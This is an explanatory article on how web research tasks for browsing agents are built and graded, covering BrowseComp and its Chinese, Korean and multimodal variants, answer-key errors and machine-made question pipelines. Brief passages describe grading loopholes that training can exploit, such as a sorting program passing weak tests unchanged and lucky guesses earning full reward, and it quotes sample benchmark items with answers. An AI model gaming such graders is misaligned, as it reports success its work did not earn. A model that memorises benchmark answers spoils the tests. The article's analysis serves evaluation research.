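# How to build and grade web research tasks for AI agents when there is no answer key

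## What makes open-ended web research harder to grade than maths or code?

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and decides its own next step until it answers. People use browsing agents to find a single obscure fact, or to survey a market or a medical literature. Longer tasks usually end in a report with citations and are called deep research, a name several companies also use for their products. OpenAI released its version in February 2025, and it works on a question for five to thirty minutes.

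Developers have to grade a browsing agent's answers, both to check whether a new version beats the old one and to train it. The relevant training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a browsing agent, the reward is the grade of its answer. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* uses "environment" to mean the task, the software through which the model works on it and the means of grading, taken together. The same environment can be used for testing and training.

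A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so its tasks need to be autogradable, meaning that a program or a model can score each answer. This is easiest when the task has a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the agent. A test stores an answer key, which its makers treat as ground truth, but the stored answers may be wrong, incomplete or out of date.

### How a program checks a sum or another program

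Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers below 100. The correct answer, 25, is in the answer key. The agent's working may run to several pages, but the grader only has to check whether the final number is 25.

Code needs a different check because many different programs can do the same job correctly. The usual grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the correct output. For a function that sorts a list, one test might input 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. The tests don't check how the function sorts the list. Training on checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Web Directions' *The RLVR Revolution*, a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, lists maths, code correctness and precise instruction following as the tasks it suits.

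These graders make mistakes too. An equality check that compares raw text will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". If the key has a misprint, the right answer fails and the wrong answer that matches the misprint earns the reward. If the tests for the sorting function contain only lists already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass all of them. An agent that reaches 25 by bad reasoning also gets full marks.

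But faults like these can be fixed. Anyone can redo the arithmetic or add an unsorted list to the tests, and the fix lasts because the number of primes below 100 doesn't change.

### What web research lacks

The question of which gene therapies for haemophilia are approved in the US looks about as simple. Isa Fulford, who led OpenAI's deep research team, demonstrated the product on this question, according to *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, a post from Inference by Sequoia that a language model drafted from the transcript of Fulford's talk. Haemophilia is an inherited disorder in which the blood lacks a protein it needs to clot, factor VIII in haemophilia A and factor IX in haemophilia B. Gene therapy gives the liver a working copy of the gene for the missing protein in a single infusion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator,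 has approved three: Hemgenix and Beqvez for haemophilia B, and Roctavian for haemophilia A.

A developer who wants ten thousand questions like this one has nowhere to get them. Maths has textbooks and competitions with worked solutions, and much published code comes with its own tests. The questions people put to a browsing agent come without answers, so somebody has to invent each task and establish its answer. Public collections exist, but they become less useful once their answers leak. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing deep research* (2025) that when it tested its agent on GAIA, a public set of real-world questions, it found the answers widely leaked online and had to block several websites to keep the test fair.

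Many research questions also have no single right answer, at least when they are asked. Lauren Reeder, an interviewer on the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, used deep research to decide whether to buy a car now or wait for the next model. The agent separated rumours from the manufacturer's past behaviour and advised waiting a couple of months. A grader could have checked the report's claims about earlier release dates, but there was no ground truth for the advice when the agent wrote it.

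Lists are also hard to grade because usually nobody has the complete one. In the same podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Fulford mentioned a friend who was thinking of starting a consumer goods company and used the agent to find similar products. No register of similar products exists. If a test maker spends a day and finds thirty, an agent that finds a genuine thirty-first will look wrong against the key. Haemophilia is an easier case because the FDA publishes a register, *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*. But it lists more than fifty products by name and manufacturer without the disease each one treats, so someone still has to work out which are for haemophilia.

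Finally, answers go out of date. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes this problem with PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to measure how often a model makes things up. The measured error rate was higher than the real one because some accurate answers were marked wrong against an outdated key. For example, the agent might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. The card gives no figure for how much of the error rate this explains.

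The haemophilia question shows how much can hang on one word. The National Bleeding Disorders Foundation's *HEMGENIX Gene Therapy Facing Temporary Global Supply Disruption* dates Hemgenix's approval to November 2022 and a worldwide stockout to 17 March 2026. Roctavian won approval in June 2023, and its maker has since pulled it from the US market, with supplies promised until the end of May 2026, according to the foundation's *BioMarin Pulls ROCTAVIAN Hemophilia A Gene Therapy From US Market*. Beqvez followed in April 2024, at a list price of $3.5 million per dose, as reported in BioSpace's *Pfizer Axes Beqvez Worldwide, Pivoting Away From Gene Therapy for Hemophilia*. Pfizer's decision to drop it became public in February 2025, the date of AABB's *Pfizer Halts Production of FDA-Approved Hemophilia B Gene Therapy* (2025). And in CSL's *Our Continued Commitment to the Hemophilia B Community*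 (2026), the maker of Hemgenix reported that limited supply had resumed in April and had reached 22 people by late July. If Beqvez counts as gone from the day of the news, the tally runs like this:

| Date | Event | Approved | Available to a new US patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Hemgenix approved | 1 | 1 |
| June 2023 | Roctavian approved | 2 | 2 |
| April 2024 | Beqvez approved | 3 | 3 |
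| February 2025 | Pfizer drops Beqvez | 3 | 2 |
| March 2026 | Hemgenix out of stock | 3 | 1 |
| April 2026 | Limited Hemgenix supply returns | 3 | 2 |
| June 2026 | Roctavian off the market | 3 | 1 |

At the end of August 2026, all three products were still on the FDA's register, so an answer key written in mid-2024 for the question with "approved" in it would still have been right more than two years later. If the question had said "available" instead, the correct answer would have changed four times between February 2025 and June 2026. A key that was correct when written would have gone out of date, which cannot happen to a count of primes.

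### How OpenAI trained its deep research agent

OpenAI's deep research agent grew out of its work on maths and code. Its first reasoning model, o1, had learned by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that the team had seen a lot of success with this approach, mostly in maths and science, and decided to try the same methods on tasks that require online research. According to the launch post, OpenAI trained the agent with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, applied to "hard browsing and reasoning tasks". OpenAI already had the training method but had to make the tasks.

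The system card gives the most specific public account of the new browsing datasets that OpenAI created for research use cases and used to train the model. The tasks ranged from objective, automatically gradable ones with ground truth answers to more open-ended ones, each with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. OpenAI scored both kinds with a model grader, or LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. The grader was a chain-of-thought model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

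Even tasks with a correct answer on file can need a model to grade them, because a browsing agent answers in prose. An agent that gives only Roctavian's scientific name, valoctocogene roxaparvovec, is right, but a plain text comparison with "Roctavian" would mark it wrong. A model can recognise the match, but it can also misjudge one, so even the objective tasks have a source of error that the count of primes does not. Longer answers are harder still to grade. The card describes the agent's output as more difficult to grade at scale, and OpenAI had to adapt several of its existing evaluations as a result.

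The team emphasised training the agent "end-to-end". Josh Tobin, who led the product with Fulford, had worked at a startup that built agents in the more common way, where a person lays out the steps and a language model makes the decisions at some of them. Tobin found that this approach quickly produced a prototype but failed in real use, because nobody could foresee every situation and the models had never been trained for the decisions they had to make. OpenAI's agent instead chose its own steps, and the training optimised for the outcome.

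The same idea applied to testing gives an end-to-end evaluation, which scores the final result and ignores the separate steps. This makes web research tests easier to design. There may be fifty sensible routes to the haemophilia answer, and the test maker does not have to list them or judge each search. But the evaluation then depends entirely on the final grade. Tobin's "number one lesson of machine learning" was that "you get what you optimize for". Tobin meant it as an argument for optimising the outcome directly, but it is equally a reason to be careful about graders, because training optimises the grade, which can differ from the outcome.

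Tobin said data quality was probably the biggest factor in how good a model turns out to be, and called the datasets one of the hidden keys to the project's success. Later in 2025 the team merged with another to build a broader agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford said reinforcement learning needs very little data compared with the first stage of training, so a small, carefully curated set can teach a new ability. Edward Sun, a researcher on both projects, described tasks that ranged from finding very niche answers on the internet to writing a long article. Sun said the team could "kind of reliably" train the model to do better at a task as long as they could grade the result.

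If that is right, what a browsing agent can learn is limited largely by what its developers can grade. The claim is plausible and comes from people who built the agent, but it rests on their testimony. Tobin, who joined partway through, made the remark about datasets as an observer. None of them described an experiment in which the same model was trained on worse data and performed worse. The system card's three-paragraph section on training doesn't give the number of tasks, the split between tasks graded against ground truth and tasks graded with rubrics, or the grader's error rate. Fulford also said that the team tried during training to make sure citations were correct, but she didn't explain how.

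For the launch, OpenAI supplemented automatic grading by having experts in various fields rate the agent's work on tasks from their own areas. The experts judged that the agent had automated hours of difficult investigation. Its pass rate on these tasks correlated more closely with their estimated economic value than with the hours a person would need, so a task that takes a person all afternoon is not necessarily hard for the agent.

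### One question in three forms

The way a question is phrased strongly affects how much of the answer a machine can check. The haemophilia question can take three forms, and each fails at a different point.

A short-answer version might be "What was the first gene therapy that the FDA approved for adults with severe haemophilia A?" The answer is Roctavian, and the FDA's announcement used the same wording. Nearly all of the checking is mechanical, and the grader needs the trade name, the scientific name and some tolerance for spelling. The answer also won't change, because no later approval or withdrawal can affect which product came first. But the question is too easy, since one search finds the press release. Test makers get around this with inverted questions, which they write by starting from a known answer and making it hard to find but still easy to check.

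The list form asks for every gene therapy for haemophilia that the FDA has approved. A program can match the agent's names against the three in the key and count any that are missing or extra. An agent might include Hympavzi, which appears in AABB's report on the end of Beqvez. Hympavzi is an approved haemophilia drug but not a gene therapy, so the program would mark it as an extra. However, the program cannot check whether the key is correct. In a 2026 magazine article, *Why Has Gene Therapy for Hemophilia Been Slow to Catch On?*, Behen writes that "only Hemgenix for hemophilia B remains", referring to products on the market. If a test maker mistook this for a statement about approvals, the key would contain only Hemgenix, and an agent that correctly listed all three approved products would lose marks for the other two.

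The third form is a comparative report, such as one comparing the approved gene therapies for haemophilia by how well they work, how long the effect lasts, what they cost and whether a patient can get them. Grading parts of such a report is still nearly mechanical. A grader can check approval dates and list prices against a reliable source. A grader can also open each cited page and look for the claim, though this usually takes a model because the report will have paraphrased the page.

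It is harder to judge whether a correct figure is also a fair one. Fierce Pharma's *ASH*, on the five-year results of the Hemgenix trial, reports that bleeding fell by about 90% in year five, from roughly 4.2 episodes a year to 0.4. It also gives a 63% reduction over the whole period since treatment. A report could cite either number and pass a check against the source, but readers would get quite different ideas of the drug depending on which one they saw.

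Durability is harder still to grade, because the sources differ in emphasis. National Geographic's *The Breakthrough Drugs Transforming Hemophilia Care* (2026) describes the results of gene therapy as variable and the duration of the benefit as unclear. The specialist Behen quotes says that in haemophilia B, clotting factor levels tend to hold steady for many years after treatment, while in haemophilia A they are either high and falling or low and stable. A good report would explain that difference and tell the reader how far to trust it, which a grader can't check by matching a string. A model grader can probably mark a rubric line such as "distinguishes durability in haemophilia A from haemophilia B" reliably enough, but someone has to know the subject well enough to write that line.

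## How do you write a hard question whose answer is easy to check?

The short haemophilia question is too easy because one search finds the answer. An inverted question is harder because it describes the answer through facts that are awkward to search for.

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training browsing agents, gives a small example. The solver has to find the release year of a film whose cast includes the actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour*, and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. They are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. Any two of them have several films in common. Hardy and Caine are both in *Inception*, for example, and Oldman and Caine are both in *Batman Begins*. But only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three, so the answer is 2012.

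A solver has to identify three actors and compare their careers. Someone who already has the answer can confirm it by reading one cast list, and a grader with an answer key only has to check whether the agent wrote "2012". Inverted questions are useful because an author can make the search much harder without making the grading any harder.

### How OpenAI's trainers wrote BrowseComp

The best-known collection of inverted questions is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions, all written by people. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* and *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark paper, both describe the procedure, which went roughly like this:

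1. The author picks a fact to serve as the answer. It has to be short, beyond dispute and unlikely to change, which rules out anything like the number of haemophilia treatments a patient can currently get. It should also be obscure, since a famous answer is easy to guess.
2. The author collects several properties of the answer. The most useful ones apply to large groups. "Born in the 1950s" gives a solver nowhere to start, while the name of a prize and the year would give the answer away.
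3. The author joins these clues into one question and keeps adding more until the answer seems to be the only thing that fits them all.
4. The author checks that current models and quick searches fail. GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of deep research all had to get the question wrong, and the answer could not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches.
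5. A second person attempts the question. If that person finds the answer within ten minutes, the author revises the question to make it harder.

The resulting questions are hard for people. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduced a newer test of the same kind, used ten BrowseComp questions to screen the experienced annotators who would write its questions. They could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours before giving up. They needed only two correct answers to pass.

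OpenAI's models also did badly at first, partly because BrowseComp was limited to questions that those models had failed. The exception was the finished version of deep research, which solved about half. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of scores from 2025, lists deep research at 51.5%, GPT-5 at 54.9% and ChatGPT agent, the broader agent that followed deep research, at 68.9%.

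Scores have since risen a long way. The leaderboard in Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* lists several models from the first half of 2026 at around 85%, including GPT-5.5 at 84.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was first on the leaderboard with 92.2%, just ahead of the newer GPT-6 Astra. But the order at the top doesn't mean much. In a comparison of single agents on the same site, Claude Opus 5 is slightly ahead of Sol, with 90.8% to Sol's 90.4%. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, ran its own tests in August 2026. Its best combination of model and search tool, which used Opus 5, scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 91.3%, so a gap of a point or two between models could easily be chance.

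There may also be less room above these scores than there seems, because the answer key has mistakes in it. If one answer in twenty were wrong, for example, an agent that was always right would score only about 95%. *FineVerify* (2026) corrected the confirmed errors in a sample of 200 questions before testing agents on it. That sample came from *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a version of the test with a fixed set of saved pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues had already dropped the questions whose answers they could not support with evidence, so errors may be more common in the full test.

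### The second right answer

An answer key can also be wrong in a less obvious way, when the question has more than one valid answer. This is the main weakness of inverted questions. The writer starts from an answer and so knows that it fits, but doesn't know that nothing else does. Anyone can confirm that a given film matches the clues, but ruling out every other film means checking them all.

Chen and colleagues' *Bathys* describes a BrowseComp question with two correct answers. The question gives five clues about an actor, nearly all of them date ranges about a decade wide: when the actor's father was born and got married, when the actor was born and got married, and when the actor's school opened. The key has one name, but a second actor fits every clue. The question doesn't say what kind of school it means, so a professional acting studio counts. An agent that found the second actor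 and checked all five clues would still be marked wrong. The paper also lists seven other questions where the key has a misspelled name or leaves out an acceptable variant of the answer. The team noticed these errors while grading its agent and wasn't auditing the whole test, so there are probably more.

To estimate how many clues a question needs, suppose there are a million candidates, each clue is true of 5% of them, and the clues are independent, meaning that a candidate who satisfies one is no more or less likely to satisfy another. Each clue then leaves about 5% of the remaining candidates, so *k* clues leave about 1,000,000 × 0.05^*k* who match by accident.

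| Clues | Accidental matches expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | almost 100% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 1.6% |

Four clues leave about six wrong candidates who fit the question. Five leave an average of about 0.3 per question, so roughly one question in four would still have a second right answer. A careful author would want a sixth clue.

The number of accidental matches depends heavily on how vague the clues are. If each clue is true of 10% of candidates instead of 5%, five clues leave ten accidental matches. Question writers are constantly tempted to loosen clues this way, because replacing an exact date with a decade is one of the easiest ways to make a question harder to search.

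Independence is a bigger problem, because facts about one person are often correlated. In the question about the actor, a man born in the 1920s was quite likely to marry in the 1940s and have a child in the 1950s, and that child was quite likely to marry around 1980. If the father's birth and the school's founding each leave 5% of the pool, but the other three clues each leave half, the question has 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 312, accidental matches. That is a thousand times as many as five independent clues at 5% each would leave. The halves are only illustrative, but a question with five correlated clues can contain little more information than a question with two.

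Dependence between clues can also help the question writer. Few people have both won an Olympic medal and published a mathematical proof, so those two clues together narrow the field more than multiplying their separate frequencies would suggest.

### How authors look for rival answers

One remedy is to add a clue that confirms the answer but doesn't help anyone find it. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) calls these clues fingerprints and gives the example of a book that contains exactly 13 illustrations of cats. No search engine indexes books that way, but someone who has the book open can count the cats. A second annotator reviews every HyperBrowseComp question and can demand a fingerprint if other answers seem possible. In the calculation, a fingerprint might be true of one candidate in ten thousand, and it has little to do with the other clues.

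Another remedy is to use models to find other answers that fit the clues. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) ran several of the strongest AI systems on 404 questions that had already passed their difficulty checks. They then checked by hand whether any answer that differed from the key also satisfied the clues, and threw out 115 questions (28%) as a result. The question writers all had a master's degree or a PhD and long experience of web search, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a similar check, in which several models generate a broad pool of candidate answers for people to examine.

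This kind of search can reveal a second answer, but it can't prove that a question has only one. Zhou and colleagues say that uniqueness "cannot be fully guaranteed". The search is also weakest on the hardest questions, where question writers need it most. If no model gets near the intended answer, the models are unlikely to find a rival either, and the question may be unsolved because it is broken. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) audited machine-made questions and found that, among those solvers had initially failed, only 72% had a single answer. Repairs raised the figure to 90%.

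Five models with built-in search all failed on the same 244 of the 423 questions in *HyperBrowseComp*. In a small human trial, native speakers of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese solved 15 of a random sample of 30, so a good share of the questions can be solved, but it is unclear whether the other 15 can be.

### The Chinese, Korean and multimodal versions

Other teams have adapted this method, and most of them wrote new questions instead of translating BrowseComp. Zhou and colleagues argue that a translated question often turns into a simple keyword match, and that many of the sites an English search relies on have no close Chinese equivalent. Their question writers worked in Chinese and tried three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google. If the answer appeared on the first page of any of these searches, they revised the question. Of the 480 drafts, they removed 76 that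 colleagues could solve within ten minutes using a search engine, then removed others that had more than one valid answer, which left 289. OpenAI's deep research had the highest score when the test was released, at 42.9%.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules for its 300 human-verified Korean questions, which it keeps separate from another 100 machine-made ones. Each question must require at least four steps or clues, the evidence must be available as text on public web pages, and question writers could not use a language model to write it. The team checked every question by hand. Whenever a model gave a concrete answer that differed from the key, someone checked whether that answer was also valid.

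Just over half of the Korean questions are chains, in which the solver needs each result to find the next. One published example starts from a question in a mock university entrance exam, which leads to a poem, then to the poet, then to a particular poem in the poet's tenth collection. Chains avoid much of the uniqueness problem, because a poet has only one tenth collection and there is no large pool of candidates that might contain another correct answer. But every link has to be unambiguous. If scholars disagree about what counts as the poet's first collection, the numbering shifts and the final answer changes.

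GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on the Korean questions, against 84.4% on BrowseComp. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Lee and colleagues allowed only ten searches per question. When they doubled the limit for two weaker models on a mixed sample of 100 questions, one lost a point and the other gained four. The limit may not explain much of the gap, then, but they didn't repeat this test with GPT-5.5. The questions were also hard for people. Native speakers with 30 minutes each solved 1 of 30, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. But the time limit was too short for the human score to show whether the questions are sound.

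The multimodal versions add images and video. MM-BrowseComp, from 2025, has 224 questions written by experts, and 57% of them include visual input, according to *VisSearch-Bench* (2026). For grading, it adds a checklist of the reasoning needed to reach each answer. Under the strict score, an agent gets credit only if it has both the right answer and the supporting evidence. This catches lucky guesses but makes grading more complicated.

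Two later papers, *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026) and *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), object that the decisive evidence in MM-BrowseComp often sits in videos or special files that an agent's tools can't open. An agent might then fail because of its software and not because it searched badly. Experts wrote the VisBrowse-Bench questions from publicly available data. The 300 questions in BrowseComp-V³ use only evidence that public search tools can reach, and each is divided into sub-goals so that graders can see an agent's progress even when its final answer is wrong. People with PhD-level expertise solved 68% of the questions within 30 minutes per question. The best model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, solved 39% but completed 66% of the sub-goals, so it often made substantial progress on questions it didn't solve.

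*HyperBrowseComp* combines the two directions. Its questions are in 13 languages, and about 64% of them need something other than text. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 31.7%, using Google's own search. When Aji and colleagues switched to an outside search service, Gemini's score fell to 22.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 19.2% to 26.7%. The best model on this test therefore depends on the search tool.

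### What a short answer leaves untested

BrowseComp measures persistence and ingenuity in finding a fact. InfoQ reported that OpenAI compared it to programming competitions, which are an "incomplete but useful" measure of coding ability.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent found the fact by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models BrowseComp questions with no web access and four attempts at each, and the best model answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once. The facts behind these questions are stable by design, so they may well have been in the model's training data. Aji and colleagues tried to limit this problem by running seven models offline and dropping 77 of their 500 candidate questions.

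Questions with easily checked answers also don't test synthesis. An agent may read fifty pages to identify a film, but once it has the title it can discard the rest. In the comparison of haemophilia treatments, the hard part comes after the agent has gathered the facts, when it has to explain why the same trial gives two quite different figures for the fall in bleeding and what a patient should make of them.

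An inverted question also does little to test how well an agent judges sources. The question writer has chosen clues that agree with one another, so a candidate that fits all of them is almost certainly right, even if the agent found it on a poor website. Seal-0 comes closer to testing that judgement, because web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results for its questions. In the comparison table in *Bathys*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 83.4% on BrowseComp but 61.3% on Seal-0. This gap only suggests that the model is weaker at judging sources, because the two tests also differ in other ways.

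Guaranteeing exactly one answer also helps the agent, because it can stop as soon as it finds an answer that meets every condition. Fulford's friend, who was looking for products similar to a planned one, had no such signal. In real research the right conclusion may be that nobody knows, and a test scored only on accuracy gives no credit for admitting it. In the Korean trial, GPT-5.5 answered 24 of 60 questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10. Both count as failures, although a user would much rather get no answer than a wrong one.

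Finally, unlike people who ask real questions, the writer of an inverted question has tried to remove every ambiguity before the agent sees it. Someone who wants to know which haemophilia gene therapies "there are" may mean the approved ones or the ones a patient can get, and the most useful response might be to ask which they mean. In BrowseComp, the agent has nobody to ask, and the grader would mark a request for clarification as wrong.

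## How are such tasks generated by machine for training?

People wrote all 1,266 questions in BrowseComp. That is enough for a test, but training sets for browsing agents often have tens of thousands of questions, and few developers could pay people to write that many hard ones.

Older question sets are large enough but too easy. Natural Questions has over 300,000 questions, but each usually takes only one search, and HotpotQA's roughly 100,000 questions rarely take more than a few. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on only these two sets made few searches and did badly on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp that uses saved pages. Training on questions from the paper's own pipeline, InfoSeek, gave better results, and the full InfoSeek set, which includes the most complex questions, did better still. Some of that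 last gain may come from the larger number of questions, since the paper found that quantity also helps.

InfoSeek uses language models to write the questions. It produced 52,138 of them for $571.80, or about a cent each. Having people review every question isn't practical at that price, so the checking has to be automatic too.

### From a web page to a question

Most pipelines follow roughly the same steps:

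1. Choose a seed page, such as a Wikipedia article. Its subject often becomes the answer.
2. Follow links or run searches to find related pages, and record how their subjects connect.
3. Replace names, dates and numbers with vaguer descriptions.
4. Have a language model turn the facts into a question, and store the answer with the pages that support it.
5. Filter out questions that are too easy, ambiguous or broken.

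Like the human authors of inverted questions, the pipeline starts from the answer, so grading stays easy.

Xia and colleagues illustrate InfoSeek with Alan Turing. The plain question asks for a London-born mathematician who studied at Cambridge and earned a PhD at Princeton in 1938. InfoSeek then replaces "London" with a small puzzle of its own, a European city with over five million people where English is the official language. In terms of sets, where ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common, the solver has to work out:

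City = {European cities} ∩ {places where English is official} ∩ {places with over five million people} = {London}

Answer = {people born in City} ∩ {Cambridge students} ∩ {Princeton PhDs of 1938} = {Turing}

InfoSeek builds each task as a hierarchical constraint satisfaction problem, the paper's term for a list of conditions, some of which contain further lists. The conditions form a tree with the answer at the root. InfoSeek grows the tree by attaching several facts to an entity that together identify it, or by following a link to a new entity, which makes the chain longer. In the first version of the paper, published under the same title by Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), one model plans where the tree should grow and a second reads the pages and picks the facts. Most of the finished trees have four to six entities or facts.

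Two clues can't be used together if everything that matches one also matches the other. For example, "born in London" makes "born in England" redundant. This rule also prevents any single clue from identifying the answer on its own. The answer matches every clue, so a clue that matched only the answer would make all the others redundant.

But two clues together can still reveal the answer. A search for a Cambridge mathematician with a Princeton PhD from 1938 would find Turing without the solver having to identify the city, so the question takes one stage instead of the two it appears to need. Xia and colleagues call this overdetermination. The opposite fault, underdetermination, is the familiar problem of a second right answer.

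Replacing names with descriptions can introduce that fault. The paper describes Princeton only as an 18th-century university close to the Atlantic with more than 70 Nobel laureates, and Columbia also fits that description. The ambiguity does little harm in a question about Turing, because the other clues rule out Columbia. But if the question asked for the university, a grader using the key would mark a correct answer wrong.

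### Adding vagueness on purpose

SailorFog-QA, a training set from Alibaba, relies much more heavily on vagueness. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts from a rare entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searches the web for related ones. At each step, the pipeline either moves on to a new entity or expands an earlier one. This produces a tangled graph in which the same entity can connect to several others. A language model then writes a question about a small piece of the graph and blurs the details. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", the founder of an institution becomes someone with the initial F, and a precise market share becomes "less than 1%".

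OpenAI's o4-mini, with browsing tools, answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.2% on the training set for an earlier agent, WebDancer, and 26.3% on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues inspected the questions by hand and found that some had no unique answer, so the scores reflect ambiguity as well as difficulty. Li and colleagues guarantee only that the stored answer fits the clues, and plenty of other answers could fit clues like "around the mid-5th century".

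Even the weaker guarantee depends on the pipeline extracting facts correctly from its sources. One published question asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital, with a melody by someone who trained in western Colombia. The answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. A song of that name may fit, but the answer looks more like a mistake. Human checking would be slow, since Li and colleagues judged that people could not solve these questions within about two hours.

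The second version of the dataset has over 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, and its graphs contain more loops. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebSailor-V2* that earlier pipelines mostly produced trees, while real-world facts also form loops. Their graphs average about 30 entities with 2.5 links each. Since each link joins two entities, that comes to 37 or 38 links, eight or nine more than a tree of 30 entities would have, and each extra link closes a loop. Loops make a question harder to split into parts that can be solved separately. If the solver has to identify a composer and a poet from separate clues, and the two went to the same school, each candidate for one has to be checked against the candidates for the other.

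The new version also varies the kinds of uncertainty. Some questions include plausible but false details, such as the publication year of a different paper by the same author, and the agent has to notice the contradiction.

### What the filters catch, and what they miss

The simplest filter removes questions that a model can answer without searching. If an agent can identify the mathematician as Turing without searching, it can still earn the full reward, and training will encourage it not to search. Xia and colleagues gave their questions to Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, without access to documents, and deleted the 2% that it answered correctly.

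The result depends on which model does the filtering. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, answered 8.4% of InfoSeek's questions from memory when it could reason step by step first. A developer training a strong agent therefore needs an equally strong model for this filter, or the agent will already know the answers to some of the questions that remain.

A second filter removes questions that are too easy to search. A question can combine facts from four pages and still be easy to search if it shares an unusual phrase with the one page that contains the answer. In *TRACE*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Tao, Peng and colleagues have a model reject any question that a trivial query would answer. Their pipeline also does more than most to choose between drafts. It starts from one document and retrieves others on related subjects. A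 language model then writes several candidate questions, each with an answer and a chain of reasoning across the documents. Each question must follow one of five templates, such as comparing two disguised entities or counting the members of a set.

If a candidate question fails a check, the model gets the reason and tries again, up to a limit. One check requires the reasoning to cite at least two different web addresses, and another rejects questions where one of the cited documents is unnecessary. The pipeline then scores the questions that pass and keeps the best one for each starting document. The score favours questions that needed fewer rewrites, draw on more documents and have longer chains of reasoning.

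That last preference is questionable. The model that wrote the question also wrote the chain, so a long chain shows how the model connected the facts, but a solver may find a shorter way. Tao and colleagues analyse five successful attempts by their agent in detail. In two, the agent first pasted the whole question into the search tool, and the results of that one search largely settled the answer. They chose these attempts to illustrate a point about training, so two in five is not an estimate of how often this happens, but the check for trivial queries clearly missed some.

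Some of the questions are also easy to guess. Four of the five failed attempts in the same analysis were on questions that ask for a count, and the right count was always one or two. One question asks how many of two sisters a sentence mentions, so the answer can only be zero, one or two, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Guessable questions do more harm in training than in a test, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a real discovery.

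A third filter is meant to remove questions with more than one valid answer. InfoSeek gives another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the question and the pages that support the answer, mixed with irrelevant ones. It drops the question if the model answers incorrectly, finds several possible answers or finds none. TRACE gives a separate model the question and the source documents, but not the proposed answer. It keeps the question only if the model reaches the same answer.

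These checks catch invented answers and badly worded questions. They are much worse at catching questions with more than one correct answer, because the model sees only the pages it is given and a second answer is usually on another page. The BrowseComp question with two matching actors would probably have passed, since its source pages would have described only one of them. Finding the second actor requires searching the open web, and a thorough search would cost far more than a cent per question.

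Imperfect questions can still be useful for training. After training on TRACE's questions with a reward for the final answer alone, a small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 7.2% to 30.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24.2% to 38.8% on GAIA, which it answered using the live web. On the full BrowseComp, it improved only from 3.3% to 5.1%.

### Questions built around known failures

Another way to make hard questions is to target the errors that agents make. Lee and colleagues did this for the 100 machine-made questions in K-BrowseComp. They sorted agents' errors on their human-written Korean questions into nine types and aimed the new questions at eight of them, including misreading a table or database, choosing the wrong search result, and finding a candidate that meets only some of the conditions. They left out the ninth, malformed output, because it has little to do with a question's content.

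Claude Opus 4.7 then received a Korean web page and a type of failure to aim for. It wrote a question backwards from the page, leaving out the page's address and its most recognisable name, and could revise the question over four rounds. Each question had to pass three filters in order:

1. The answer must not appear in the results of several web searches.
2. A model that has the full page must be able to find the answer in it.
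3. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which can search but don't have the page, must both fail.

Of 268 candidates, 100 passed. Most of the others were rejected because a search turned up the answer directly. Of the 100 that passed, 59 exposed trouble reading tables and similar pages, by far the most common weakness.

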